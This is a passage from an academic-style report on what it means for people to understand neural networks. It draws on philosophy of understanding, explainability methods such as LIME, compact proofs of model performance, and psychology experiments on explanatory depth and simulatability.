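Lynch argues that the state which does all this is more like a belief than like grasping. Grasping is something a person does, with effort, and it is available to conscious attention, whereas a person can be in this state without thinking about it and can even forget that they understand something. He adds that calling the state "grasping" would not explain why people value understanding more highly than other knowledge, since a person might also know about dependencies without understanding them.

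Lynch therefore treats grasping as part of the act of coming to understand rather than part of the state of understanding. He then defines the state partly by that act. He compares this with a belief about what is in one's field of view, which is the kind of belief it is partly because it came from visual experience. For Lynch, understanding is usually a belief about dependencies that has the effects just described, and that the person holds *because* she grasped those dependencies.

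Lynch regards the act of understanding as creative in a modest sense. The person uses her own imagination to put together ideas that are new and useful to her, and she feels that she could not have had them earlier. A child who sees for the first time why 0.150 is smaller than 0.5 meets these conditions, even though many children have seen it before her. Lynch thinks this creativity helps explain why people value understanding for its own sake. Drawing a trivial conclusion from something one already understands does not count as a separate act of understanding.

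By his definition, lasting understanding requires having first grasped something. But he does not show that grasping produces anything lasting. The case of the woman who forgot the proof about odd numbers within an hour is consistent with his definition. How a belief arose also doesn't determine how widely it applies, since the dependencies that someone grasped may be those of a single prompt.

The requirement about origin is also open to doubt. Two researchers could make all the same predictions about a network, for the same reasons, even if one worked everything out and the other acquired the ability overnight through a freak event in her brain. Lynch has to say that only the first understands the network, yet either could tell someone what it would do next. His account is more convincing as a description of how people normally come to understand things than as an account of what understanding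 is.

Gradual learning is a harder test, because there may be no moment when the person came to understand. Lynch considers someone who slowly sees why a theorem follows from its premises. He replies that the act of understanding need not be sudden, and that it still feels like progress towards something she could not have understood before. This is plausible for a proof, where she can attend to each step, but less so for a skill that builds up through practice. Páez describes a student who learns rules of logic from textbook examples. Her understanding depends on the examples at first, then gradually depends on them less as she gets better at using the rules in new situations.

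Lynch could argue that she had a small insight with every exercise, because he requires only that the act be available to her attention, not that she notice it. But then the state came from dozens of episodes and the practice between them, and few of those episodes need have involved an explanation. Wittgenstein's man who simply continues the series, without any particular thought, is even harder to fit into Lynch's account. Lynch gives good support to the idea that people build mental models through episodes, but very little to the idea that one episode is enough.

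### Can an explainer pass on understanding?

If people have to come to understand things for themselves, it is unclear how a written explanation of a network could give its readers understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Myles Burnyeat argued in 1980 that understanding does not pass from speaker to hearer the way knowledge normally does. Someone who hears that the next train arrives at 4:15 thereby knows it, but a student who hears a good explanation of type 2 diabetes may not come to see what the teacher sees. Linda Zagzebski explains the difference by saying that each person has to do the seeing first-hand, while Hills says that a skill is hard to pass on.

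Lynch agrees with them. If a reliable person tells me that whales are mammals, I know it with no effort. That person can also explain why they are mammals, but I do not understand why until I have drawn the connections myself. He compares this to teaching art, where the teacher can supply techniques and even ideas for paintings but cannot do the student's creating for her.

On the other side, Grimm's latecomer who explains the delay by saying "traffic" seems to pass on understanding about as easily as a station announcer passes on a time. Kenneth Boyd agrees that this can happen when the hearer already has the right conceptual background. Allan Hazlett and Boyd also answer Zagzebski's point that each hearer must do her own grasping. Nobody can believe anything on another person's behalf either, yet speakers pass on knowledge all the time, and knowledge involves belief. So an explainer can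 pass on understanding even though the hearer must do the grasping herself.

This seems to me a good answer to Zagzebski but not to Hills. People need no training to believe that a train is coming, but they may need a lot to use an explanation in new cases. An interpretability researcher who has worked through many attribution graphs might learn as much from "it went through Texas" as Grimm's listener learns from "traffic", while a newcomer would learn only a piece of information about Texas.

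Strevens can partly agree with both sides. He accepts that teachers pass on the recognitional abilities that make up grasp, and notes that even experts normally acquire them this way. But he requires that the learner can afterwards use them without the teacher's help.

### Explaining one decision

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls a system explainable to someone when it comes with an explanation that puts her in a position to understand why it made its decision. He counts her as understanding the decision if she also accepts the explanation and can exploit and manipulate the causal information it contains. In line with Achinstein's approach, he treats explanations as acts of communication for a particular audience, so a system may be explainable to its developers but not to a loan applicant.

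His main example is LIME, which Kästner and Crook also discuss. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application. It records how the network classifies each copy, fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and reports which features most affected the classification. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures.

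Boris Babic and colleagues object that such methods rationalise decisions and give only "ersatz understanding". The linear model works quite differently from the network and sometimes disagrees with it. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that they rule out real understanding. He points to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas and treats its molecules as if they did not interact. They do interact, yet students who learn the law understand gases better. The false assumption keeps the law simple and signals that the interactions make little difference in the conditions where the law works. Similarly, when LIME greys out everything except the snow, it misdescribes the network's calculation but correctly signals that the animals hardly mattered.

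The comparison is a good one, but physicists know where the gas law stops working. Suppose someone applies LIME's method at x = 2 to the two-unit network with c = +1, and all the altered inputs are positive. The linear model will be "output = x", which agrees with the network on all of them. At x = −3 it gives −3, while the network gives 3, and the reader cannot tell from the explanation that the network's behavior changes at zero. Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, whom Páez quotes, hold that a local approximation may mislead people who do not know its limits. Fleisher shows that an inaccurate explanation can give understanding, but many recipients may still get none.

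### One decision and the whole network

Páez argues that the loan applicant cannot understand a single decision without some understanding of the network that made it. Researchers usually distinguish explaining a decision after the fact from making the network itself transparent, but he thinks both give the same type of understanding at different levels. He relies on Grimm's argument that understanding why something happened is a local case of understanding a system. Someone who has only heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet cannot say how an eruption like Krakatoa's in 1883 would affect temperatures, because that requires a basic understanding of the atmosphere. Similarly, a person who understands why the network refused a loan should be able to say what it would have done with a different application, and so needs some idea of how it works.

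If Páez is right, an explanation of a decision gives no understanding of it to someone who lacks even a rough mental model of the network. His argument depends on a strict view of what counts as counterfactual, or what-if, reasoning. Many explanation tools let people change an input and see the new decision, but he holds that these users are generalising from a few observations rather than reasoning from knowledge of how the network works.

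The two-unit network partly supports Páez's view. A user who tries x = 1, 2 and 5 will probably conclude that the output always equals the input, which is false for two of the three networks. But one more trial, at x = −1, would correct her mistake, and Páez himself writes that adjusting a system and watching the effects is a way to begin understanding it.

He recommends simple substitutes for the whole network, such as decision trees, and compares them to a subway map, which distorts distances but shows the right lines and stations. Yet researchers often fit these substitutes to the network's inputs and outputs. A decision tree can organise those observations far better than a person trying out inputs can, but it need not resemble anything the network does internally. It therefore may not provide the theoretical knowledge that he says tinkering lacks.

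"How the network works" can mean several things. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes knowing the algorithm that a system follows, knowing how the code implements it, and knowing what happened in a single run on particular hardware with particular data. For the two-unit network, the algorithm is the formula with its value of *c*. If a memory fault altered a number during a run, someone who knew the algorithm perfectly could still be unable to explain the wrong answer. So a complete mental model of the algorithm is not always enough to understand an output. A record of the run would reveal the fault, but not what the network does at other inputs. In a large trained network, the algorithm is usually the hardest of the three to know, because engineers wrote the code but training set the weights.

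In *What Is Interpretability?* (2021), Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher argue that complexity never makes a thing unexplainable. They apply Hempel's pattern to an image classifier, deducing the classification from the network's weights, connections and input values, together with the rule that it picks the most probable class. For the two-unit network, the explanation would be that *c* is −1, *x* is −3 and the units follow the ReLU rule, so the output is −3. An explanation of a language model's output would have billions of premises. Erasmus and colleagues accept that extra premises may make an explanation harder to understand, but they hold that it is still an explanation. They reserve "interpretation" for turning an explanation into a more understandable one, which people can do locally or globally.

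Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI* that Hempel required general laws, whereas the weights of one network are particular facts about it. He is right about Hempel, but the deduction is valid whether or not the weights count as laws. He also claims that no one can verify the weights in the hidden layers, partly because training could have produced many different sets of weights with similar accuracy. This is a real obstacle for outsiders, but anyone who has the network's file can check which weights it has, even if many others would have worked.

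Páez has a stronger case about global explanation. The accounts that Erasmus and colleagues borrow from the philosophy of science explain particular facts or events, so they may cover a single output but not the function that the network computes across all inputs. A simple substitute for the whole network might explain that function, but Erasmus and colleagues require explanations to be true, and Páez holds that substitutes never are. He cites Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original and make it unnecessary. Her conclusion holds only for networks whose behaviour has no exact shorter description. The two-unit network with c = −1 has one: "the output equals the input" matches all of its outputs and is much simpler than the network.

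Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" to "explainable AI". He now judges people's understanding of a system by how successfully they use it, which includes drawing correct what-if inferences, repairing or improving the system, and gaming it. By this standard, a borrower who has found by trial and error which salary figure will get her the loan shows some understanding of the network. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that trying out inputs is no substitute for knowing how the network works. She also would not count as understanding the network under Sharkey and colleagues' definition, which requires knowledge of mechanisms.

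## Formal work on how far a trained network can be summarised

The description "the output equals the input" is easy to remember and matches every output of the two-unit network with c = −1. Nobody can remember a billion weights, so whether a person could have a mental model of a large network depends on how short a useful description of it can be.

### Why a trained network may have no short description

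Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that networks with impressive abilities probably can't be described briefly enough for people to understand them. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Those weights describe the network completely, yet Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they understood how such a network tells a cat from a dog. They concluded that meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description.

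Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compactness with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similar set of rules for Go. They estimate that even the reasonably probable games of Go number about 10¹⁶⁰⁰, counting 800 moves with 100 possibilities each. People have long tried to distil good play into instruction books, largely without success, because any short list of rules leaves out much that would still improve a player's game.

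Image recognition looks similar. Researchers can shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but when Lillicrap and Kording were writing, it was hard to get below about 100,000 adjustable values, and the shrunken networks were no more readable than the originals. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the complexity of the world. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a network with knowledge of balloons has to store them, along with similar facts about thousands of other things.

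A single rule can reduce the number of possible Go games by far more than half, because it can apply at every move. One that ruled out half the candidate moves each time would cut the number from 100⁸⁰⁰ to 50⁸⁰⁰, or from 10¹⁶⁰⁰ to about 10¹³⁵⁹. This weakens part of Lillicrap and Kording's argument about Go. They point out that knowledge which halves the number of games is essentially useless, because half of an astronomical number is still astronomical. Their conclusion still holds, because even the smaller number is far too many games for anyone to go through.

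### Does understanding need a complete summary?

Showing that no compact description does what the network does is still far from showing that nobody can understand the network. Lillicrap and Kording set a demanding standard for a useful description, which is that it should let programmers write the network without training it. Olah's team met this standard for the curve circuit in InceptionV1, but nobody has come close for a whole network of that size.

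A person can understand something that can't be compressed much. The numbers in a telephone directory follow no pattern, so nobody can shorten it much, but anyone who knows that it lists names alphabetically, with a number beside each, understands how it works and can find any number. If a network also keeps general procedures separate from stored facts, a researcher could learn the procedures and look up the facts in the network. The Dallas example suggests this kind of separation, with a general route from city to state to capital and particular facts about Texas. Whether most of a language model works this way is an empirical question. If procedures and facts are thoroughly mixed, Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism is much better justified.

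Physicists cannot track every atom in a gas, but they can predict and control it using a few variables such as temperature and pressure. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar mid-level description of the brain, and Lillicrap and Kording agree that a lossy account of something such as eye movements could be useful. They doubt that the comparison with a gas extends to more complicated abilities. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. A trained network's weights likewise carry traces of its training data.

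Lillicrap and Kording add that a compact mid-level description cannot work in domains where the environment has no compact description. This is plausible if the description must itself play Go or recognise balloons. But a researcher who wants to predict when a network will confuse a labelled apple with a phone does not need a description that can recognise apples. On Dellsén's account, a partial description may be comprehensive enough for understanding, depending on the context. So Lillicrap and Kording give good reasons to think that nobody will hold a complete account of a large network in their head, but not that nobody will understand how it does anything.

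They also mostly infer a network's complexity from the complexity of its task, but a network may solve a simple task in a complicated way. The proofs described later in this section concern a task that can be stated in one line, yet the networks that perform it still contain parts that researchers cannot summarise.

### Understanding the training recipe

Lillicrap and Kording propose that people understand how to produce these networks much better than they understand the trained networks. The papers on AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo, which plays Go, specify the architecture, the measure of error, the learning rule and the optimisation method, all of which fit into short equations. A reader can use them to build a similar system or adapt it to a new problem, which would be hard with only the finished weights.

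This kind of understanding carries over well, because the recipe still applies when engineers retrain the network, but it may reveal little about the particular network that training produced. Suppose engineers train the two-unit network only on positive numbers, starting from a random value of *c*. The usual learning rule changes *c* in proportion to the activation of unit 2, which is 0 for every positive input, so *c* never changes. Someone who knows the whole recipe except the starting value of *c* cannot predict the network's output at x = −3.

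People may not understand the recipe well either. We can "undeniably understand these lines of code," as Lillicrap and Kording write, without knowing why the procedure works. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which appeared in April 2026, describes today's training methods as largely the product of trial and error. It argues that a real theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, is now emerging. It also argues that the main obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access, since researchers can record every weight at every step of training.

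Learning mechanics looks for laws about coarse, measurable quantities instead of tracking individual weights. One such law concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far the weights move at each step. A network's error can be pictured as a landscape over all possible weights, with curvature λ in its most sharply curved direction. If the landscape is a simple bowl, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom along that direction by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights jump across the bowl but land closer to the bottom. With λ = 25, it is −1.5, and each jump takes them further away. The boundary between the two cases is λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. In experiments that used all the training data at every step, λ rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. Researchers can explain fairly well why λ stops at that value, but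 not why it rises in realistic networks.

Scaling laws are more useful in practice. Within a family of architectures, a network's error on new data falls along a predictable curve as engineers increase its size, training data and computing power. No theory can yet reliably predict how steep the curve will be.

Some of this work revives the comparison with gases. When the layers of a network are extremely wide, theorists can often describe the units as a population and ignore what each one does. Lillicrap and Kording thought this kind of simplification unlikely to suit brains. It works for questions about how training proceeds, but the 2026 paper accepts that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. A complete theory of how error falls during training would not explain why a network answered "Austin". In the paper's analogy, learning mechanics is expected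 to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability the biology.

### Understanding as compression

In 2019 Daniel Wilkenfeld, who had earlier defined understanding in terms of the ability to manipulate a representation, linked it to compression. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi present his view, someone understands a series of observations if they have a shorter explanation from which they could reproduce them or predict new ones. The positions of an ideal pendulum over an hour would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting position are enough to regenerate it. Purely random data contain no regularities to exploit, so on this view nobody can understand them.

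This would explain why Lillicrap and Kording think compactness matters so much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression is not enough for understanding. A zip file is shorter than the document it encodes and preserves every word, but it is no easier to understand. People need a compression they can unpack in their heads, and whether they can do so depends on what they already know.

The best compression of a network's behaviour can be a poor account of its mechanism. For example, "the output equals the input" describes what the network does but leaves out both hidden units.

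### Faithfulness to the network's own steps

When Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a good account of the mechanism, they assume that the network already contains an explanation for it to match. A network that handles new cases well must have learned regularities from its training data, and its internal steps from input to output amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to extract that explanation.

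They support this with an argument philosophers have long made about science. If electrons did not exist, or theories about them were not even roughly true, the success of those theories would be a miracle. Similarly, a network's success on new data would be miraculous if its internal representations corresponded to nothing in the world. And it would be a strange coincidence if a researcher's account correctly predicted the activations at every layer, even after she intervened, but was badly wrong.

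The argument about researchers' accounts is stronger than the one about networks. Requiring an account to predict every layer excludes some accounts that succeed by luck, including the reader's rule for the two-unit network. But a network can succeed by memorising answers or combining crude rules of thumb, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, and its internal steps may then form an explanation that no one would find worth extracting.

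Their definition makes this requirement explicit. An explanation *E* is explanatorily faithful to a network *M* over a set of inputs *D* to the extent that, for inputs in *D*,

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i,

where sᵢ are the intermediate values that *E* gives and xᵢ are the activations in *M*. At x = −3, the reader's rule gives (−3, 0) for the hidden layer, but the real activations are (0, 3), so her rule is faithful only if *D* leaves out negative numbers. The definition therefore makes reach explicit, because nobody can call an explanation faithful without specifying the inputs.

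The definition of faithfulness does not specify a measure of closeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers must choose one, and a level of precision, to suit their purpose. Someone who wants only rough control of a network needs less precision than someone who must guarantee its safety. A complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input satisfies the definition perfectly, so faithfulness alone does not make an explanation good.

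Before comparing explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions that any explanation must meet to count as mechanistic:

- It concerns the network itself rather than the software around it, such as the program that picks words from a language model's predictions.
- It refers to things that are really in the network. Explaining that a pen fell because the aether pushed it describes a cause, but there is no aether.
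- It gives a continuous chain of causes. "The cube is heavy because it contains tungsten" refers to something real but skips the steps in between.
- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

The Dallas explanation makes a falsifiable prediction, since replacing Texas features with California features might not have produced "Sacramento". The explanation is less clearly a continuous chain, because the researchers' graphs leave out part of what the network computes.

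### Choosing between explanations

Several explanations can meet the four conditions and still conflict. Two research groups studied networks trained on the same small mathematical task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) collects criteria from the philosophy of science for choosing between conflicting explanations.

Some criteria concern fit with the evidence. *Accuracy* is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was meant to fit, and *fruitfulness* is the probability it gives to data that nobody had when they devised it. Fruitfulness is close to what this report calls reach. *Co-explanation* measures how much an explanation connects separate observations:

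log P(all the data | E) − Σ log P(each observation | E).

Suppose a language model refuses two requests, and *E* attributes both refusals to a single feature that is active half the time. Each refusal has probability 1/2. The probability of both would be 1/4 if they were unrelated, but it is 1/2 because one feature causes both. The explanation therefore gains log₂(2), or one bit, by connecting them, while an explanation that gave each refusal its own cause would gain nothing.

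Other criteria concern the explanation's form. *Simplicity* can be measured by the number of things an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would improve its accuracy by more than it adds in complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that explanations based on sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary, because some features hardly affect the network's output, so researchers could change them freely. They also find that circuit researchers rarely connect circuits with one another or derive general laws from them.

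They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important criteria for choosing between explanations, but say that how to measure simplicity properly in interpretability is an open question. Until researchers agree on a measure, two of them could apply the same framework and prefer different explanations.

Faithfulness, accuracy and length in bits don't measure whether anyone understands an explanation or could use it a month later. An explanation that nobody has read can score well on all three. People do affect the scores indirectly, since the length of a description depends on background theory, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of whoever will use it.

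Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture, Explanatory Optimism, about how much of a network people could understand. The weak version holds that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a suitable intelligent system, and the strong version extends this to all of it. The conjecture allows people plenty of time, memory devices and other tools, so if it is true, a researcher with good notes may be able to understand a network that she could never hold in her head. The opposite possibility is that networks rely heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for the conjecture, and they leave its precise statement to future work.

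### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If understanding lets people say more with less, knowing how a network works should make it easier to prove things about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Each number is between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The team trained 151 small networks from different random starting points, and the networks gave the right answer 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

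The network studied in detail uses attention, a mechanism that sets how much each position in the sequence contributes to the output, and it gives larger numbers more attention. Raising a number by one multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4. If the sequence contains 50, 49 and two much smaller numbers, 50 gets roughly 77 per cent of the attention and 49 gets most of the rest. The network then copies what it attends to. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but only around 0.01 per cent of sequences consist entirely of those. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position left accuracy almost unchanged.

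Measurements on all 151 networks confirmed the same account. This is evidence that the account carries over from one network to another, though all of them were one-layer networks with the same architecture and task, differing only in their random starting points.

In this study, a proof consists of a program that calculates a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The proof's length is the number of operations the program performs. The simplest proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but each extra number in the input sequence multiplies the operations by about 64.

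Knowing the mechanism makes most of these checks unnecessary. Since the attention score for each number does not depend on the others and their order barely matters, it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof covers the remaining sequences by assuming the worst about how their numbers combine. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose three numbers from 64. Shorter proofs use more of the account of the mechanism and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the account leaves unexplained.

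Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies. These four show the trade-off, with results averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the route around attention | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 61.0% |

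The second proof made the calculation about four million times shorter than the first and lost less than five percentage points. The next step made it 16 times shorter again and lost another 25 points.

The researchers also counted how many dimensions of the network's behaviour each proof left unexplained. Checking every input left 2³⁰ (64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs), while the second proof in the table left 2¹⁴. Across their strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave less unexplained. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that a more faithful account gives a better guarantee for a given proof length.

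However, a short proof indicates understanding only if what it proves is worth knowing. Two proof strategies of about 2²¹ operations each simplified the route that bypasses attention. One guaranteed an accuracy of 63.3 per cent, while the other, which used only a standard matrix decomposition to limit the remaining errors, guaranteed about 0.0003 per cent.

The measure also does not apply directly to a person. Nobody carries out two million operations in their head, but a person can easily remember that the network attends to the largest number and copies it, which is enough to predict nearly every output correctly. Proofs based on the same account guarantee only 60 or 70 per cent accuracy, because someone writing a proof cannot assume that the unexplained parts will usually be harmless. A person who only wants to predict the network's outputs can reasonably assume this from experience.

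The unexplained parts are also the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. They look like noise, and their effect may be small, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine, so its guarantee can be worthless even when the network still works. Suppose each of ten stages can be off by up to 10 per cent. Independent errors would partly cancel and might leave a total error of around 30 per cent, but in the worst case they compound to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the correct value.

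Wu and colleagues (2024), who pointed out the conflict between the two explanations of the same mathematical task, also used compact proofs, as did Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the method a gold standard for evaluating explanations, but wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks, where many features share the same units and add to the noise.

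## Experiments on what people retain from explanations

The length of a proof shows how much of a network's behaviour an account explains, but only tests on people can show whether a reader could still use the account a month later. Psychologists have tested how well people understand things like zippers and the circulation of the blood, and computer scientists have used their methods to study explanations of AI systems.

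These experiments measure three things that are easy to confuse. Suppose the reader of the two-unit network has just followed the explanation at x = −3, from which she worked out that *c* is −1. An experimenter might ask her to rate her understanding from 1 to 7, which measures *felt understanding*. He might ask for the output at x = −5 while she can still see the explanation, which measures *prediction with the explanation in view*. She can read *c* off the page and answer −5. Or he might take the explanation away and ask for the output at x = −8 a month later, which measures *later prediction without the explanation*. She can work out the answer only if she remembers the value of *c* or what the network does to negative numbers. Only this last measure bears directly on retention, and it is much weaker evidence of retention after ten minutes than after a month.

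### Felt understanding of everyday devices

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on how well people feel they understand things in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

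Participants rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it than before, an effect Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that the ratings also dropped at each later stage, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. People judged their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta much more accurately, so the effect is not just general overconfidence. Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices, and *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) studied it in children.

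Keil suggested several causes, two of which could easily affect someone reading an attribution graph. First, people may confuse what they already know with what they can work out by looking at an object. Someone holding a can opener can see which part pushes which, and may think she knew it all along. A reader with the Dallas graph on the screen can trace the route from Texas to "Austin" in the same way, without having learned it. Second, people may mistake insight into one level of a mechanism for knowledge of the levels below. A driver may know that brakes stop a car but know nothing about brake lines and pads. Similarly, a reader may know that a Texas feature promoted "Austin" but not how the network computes that feature.

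Some of the drop in ratings may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions, so people may rate how well they can use a device instead of how well they know its mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, challenged Rozenblit and Keil on similar grounds, finding that people rated themselves more accurately when told to consider the mechanism. This would make the effect less mysterious, but the confusion could still mislead researchers, since an interpretability researcher who says she understands a circuit may mean only that she knows what it is for.

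Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found in three experiments that trying to explain one phenomenon also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated ones. In two of the experiments, ratings also fell, but by less, in a control group that copied out an explanation instead of producing one. Reading a research paper is more like copying an explanation than producing one, so it may expose fewer gaps in a person's understanding.

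### What was left after a week

In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson tested whether people's lower opinion of their understanding lasts. In her first experiment, 69 students rated their understanding of twelve household devices, explained six of them, and rated all twelve again. Their average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40 on a seven-point scale, and it fell further for the devices they had not explained. This may be because they re-rated those devices last, after struggling to explain the other six.

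In the second experiment, 133 students explained six of the twelve devices and came back 7 to 10 days later. Their ratings for those six had risen slightly since the end of the first session but were still clearly below their initial level. For devices that students explained in both sessions, explaining them again lowered the average rating from 3.13 at the start of the second session to 2.93.

The students also rated six devices that had not appeared in the first session, and gave the ones they were about to explain an average of only 2.91. Wilson takes this as a sign that the lesson had spread to new devices. But every student got the same six new devices, and they may have understood humidifiers and air conditioners less well to begin with. A group that took only the second session would have helped decide between these explanations.

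Wilson waited long enough to test retention, but she measured how well the students felt they understood the devices. The students had received no explanation of the devices to remember. They stayed more modest about their own knowledge for a week, which is useful, but people can become more modest about what they know without learning anything about how a device works.

### When explaining builds a mental model

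Explaining something can also improve a person's understanding of it. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain a passage about the human circulatory system to themselves, line by line, as they read. Ten other students read the passage twice without being asked to explain it. Both groups took a test before and after reading, and the students who were asked to explain the passage improved more.

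Among the students who explained, those who produced many explanations were better than those who produced few at answering complex questions and at working out what a part of the circulatory system was for when the passage only implied it. The researchers also reconstructed each student's mental model of the system. Every student who had explained a lot arrived at the correct model, while many of the others did not.

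This is good evidence that many small explanations can add up to a mental model, though it comes from only 24 students. The comparison between frequent and infrequent explainers is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign students to these groups at random. More able or motivated students may have explained more, and would perhaps have learned more anyway. The students also produced the explanations themselves, which fits Lynch and Zagzebski's view that learners have to see the connections for themselves. The result is less encouraging for people who only read explanations that researchers have worked out.

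In 2010 Joseph Jay Williams and Tania Lombrozo proposed that explaining helps because it makes people look for general patterns. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, they showed participants robots of two invented types. Body shape was easy to notice but predicted the type of only three-quarters of the robots, while foot shape was harder to notice and predicted the type of all of them. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its type were more likely to discover the rule about feet than people who described the robots, thought aloud or studied them freely.

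Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder reported in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013) that explaining hindered learning when patterns had exceptions, because it encouraged participants to look for a broad pattern that did not cover every case.

These results concern robots and other invented categories, but they suggest a risk for anyone who studies a network one prompt at a time. The circuit for a task may change with the structure of the prompt, as it did in the grammatical task described earlier. A researcher who explains only a few prompts may therefore form a memorable rule that applies to fewer prompts than she thinks.

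### Predicting a network's outputs

Asking people to predict a network's outputs tests their understanding more directly than asking how much they understand. Researchers call a network *simulatable* to the extent that people can predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability with and without explanations in view.

The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, and after exclusions there were 2,166 responses from 39 sessions. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The income network had two hidden layers of 50 units each, which is tiny by current standards.

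Each participant saw explanations of one of five kinds:

- LIME, described earlier, listed the most influential features with a weight for each.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output would very probably stay the same.
- The prototype method showed the most similar case from a small set of stored examples. It used its own network, so these participants were predicting a different network from the others.
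- The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits to the input that ended by changing the output.
- A composite method combined the other four.

In the *forward* test, participants studied 16 inputs with the network's outputs but no explanations, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. They could not look at the examples or explanations while predicting, so they had to rely on memory.

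In the *counterfactual* test, participants saw an input, the network's output and an altered input, and predicted the network's output for the altered input. They did this first without explanations and then while they could see an explanation of the original output.

Hase and Bansal tried to prevent participants from predicting a network's outputs without understanding the network. They used inputs on which the networks were wrong half the time, so guessing the correct answer for a review or an income record would not help participants predict the output. They also tested participants on different inputs from the ones explained, because a LIME explanation practically reveals the output.

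In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two computer systems that predict how far an object will fall. One looks up stored observations and scores 83 per cent on a test. The other uses Newton's equation but ignores air resistance, and scores 76 per cent. The lookup table scores higher even though it contains no account of how distance depends on time. Similarly, a person who memorised a network's outputs could outscore someone who understood its general behaviour, as long as the test used only inputs they had both already seen.

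Before seeing explanations, participants were right about 70 per cent of the time in the forward test and 63 per cent in the counterfactual test. The table gives the change in percentage points after they saw explanations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Explanation method | Forward test, explanations out of view | Counterfactual test, explanations in view |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
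| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

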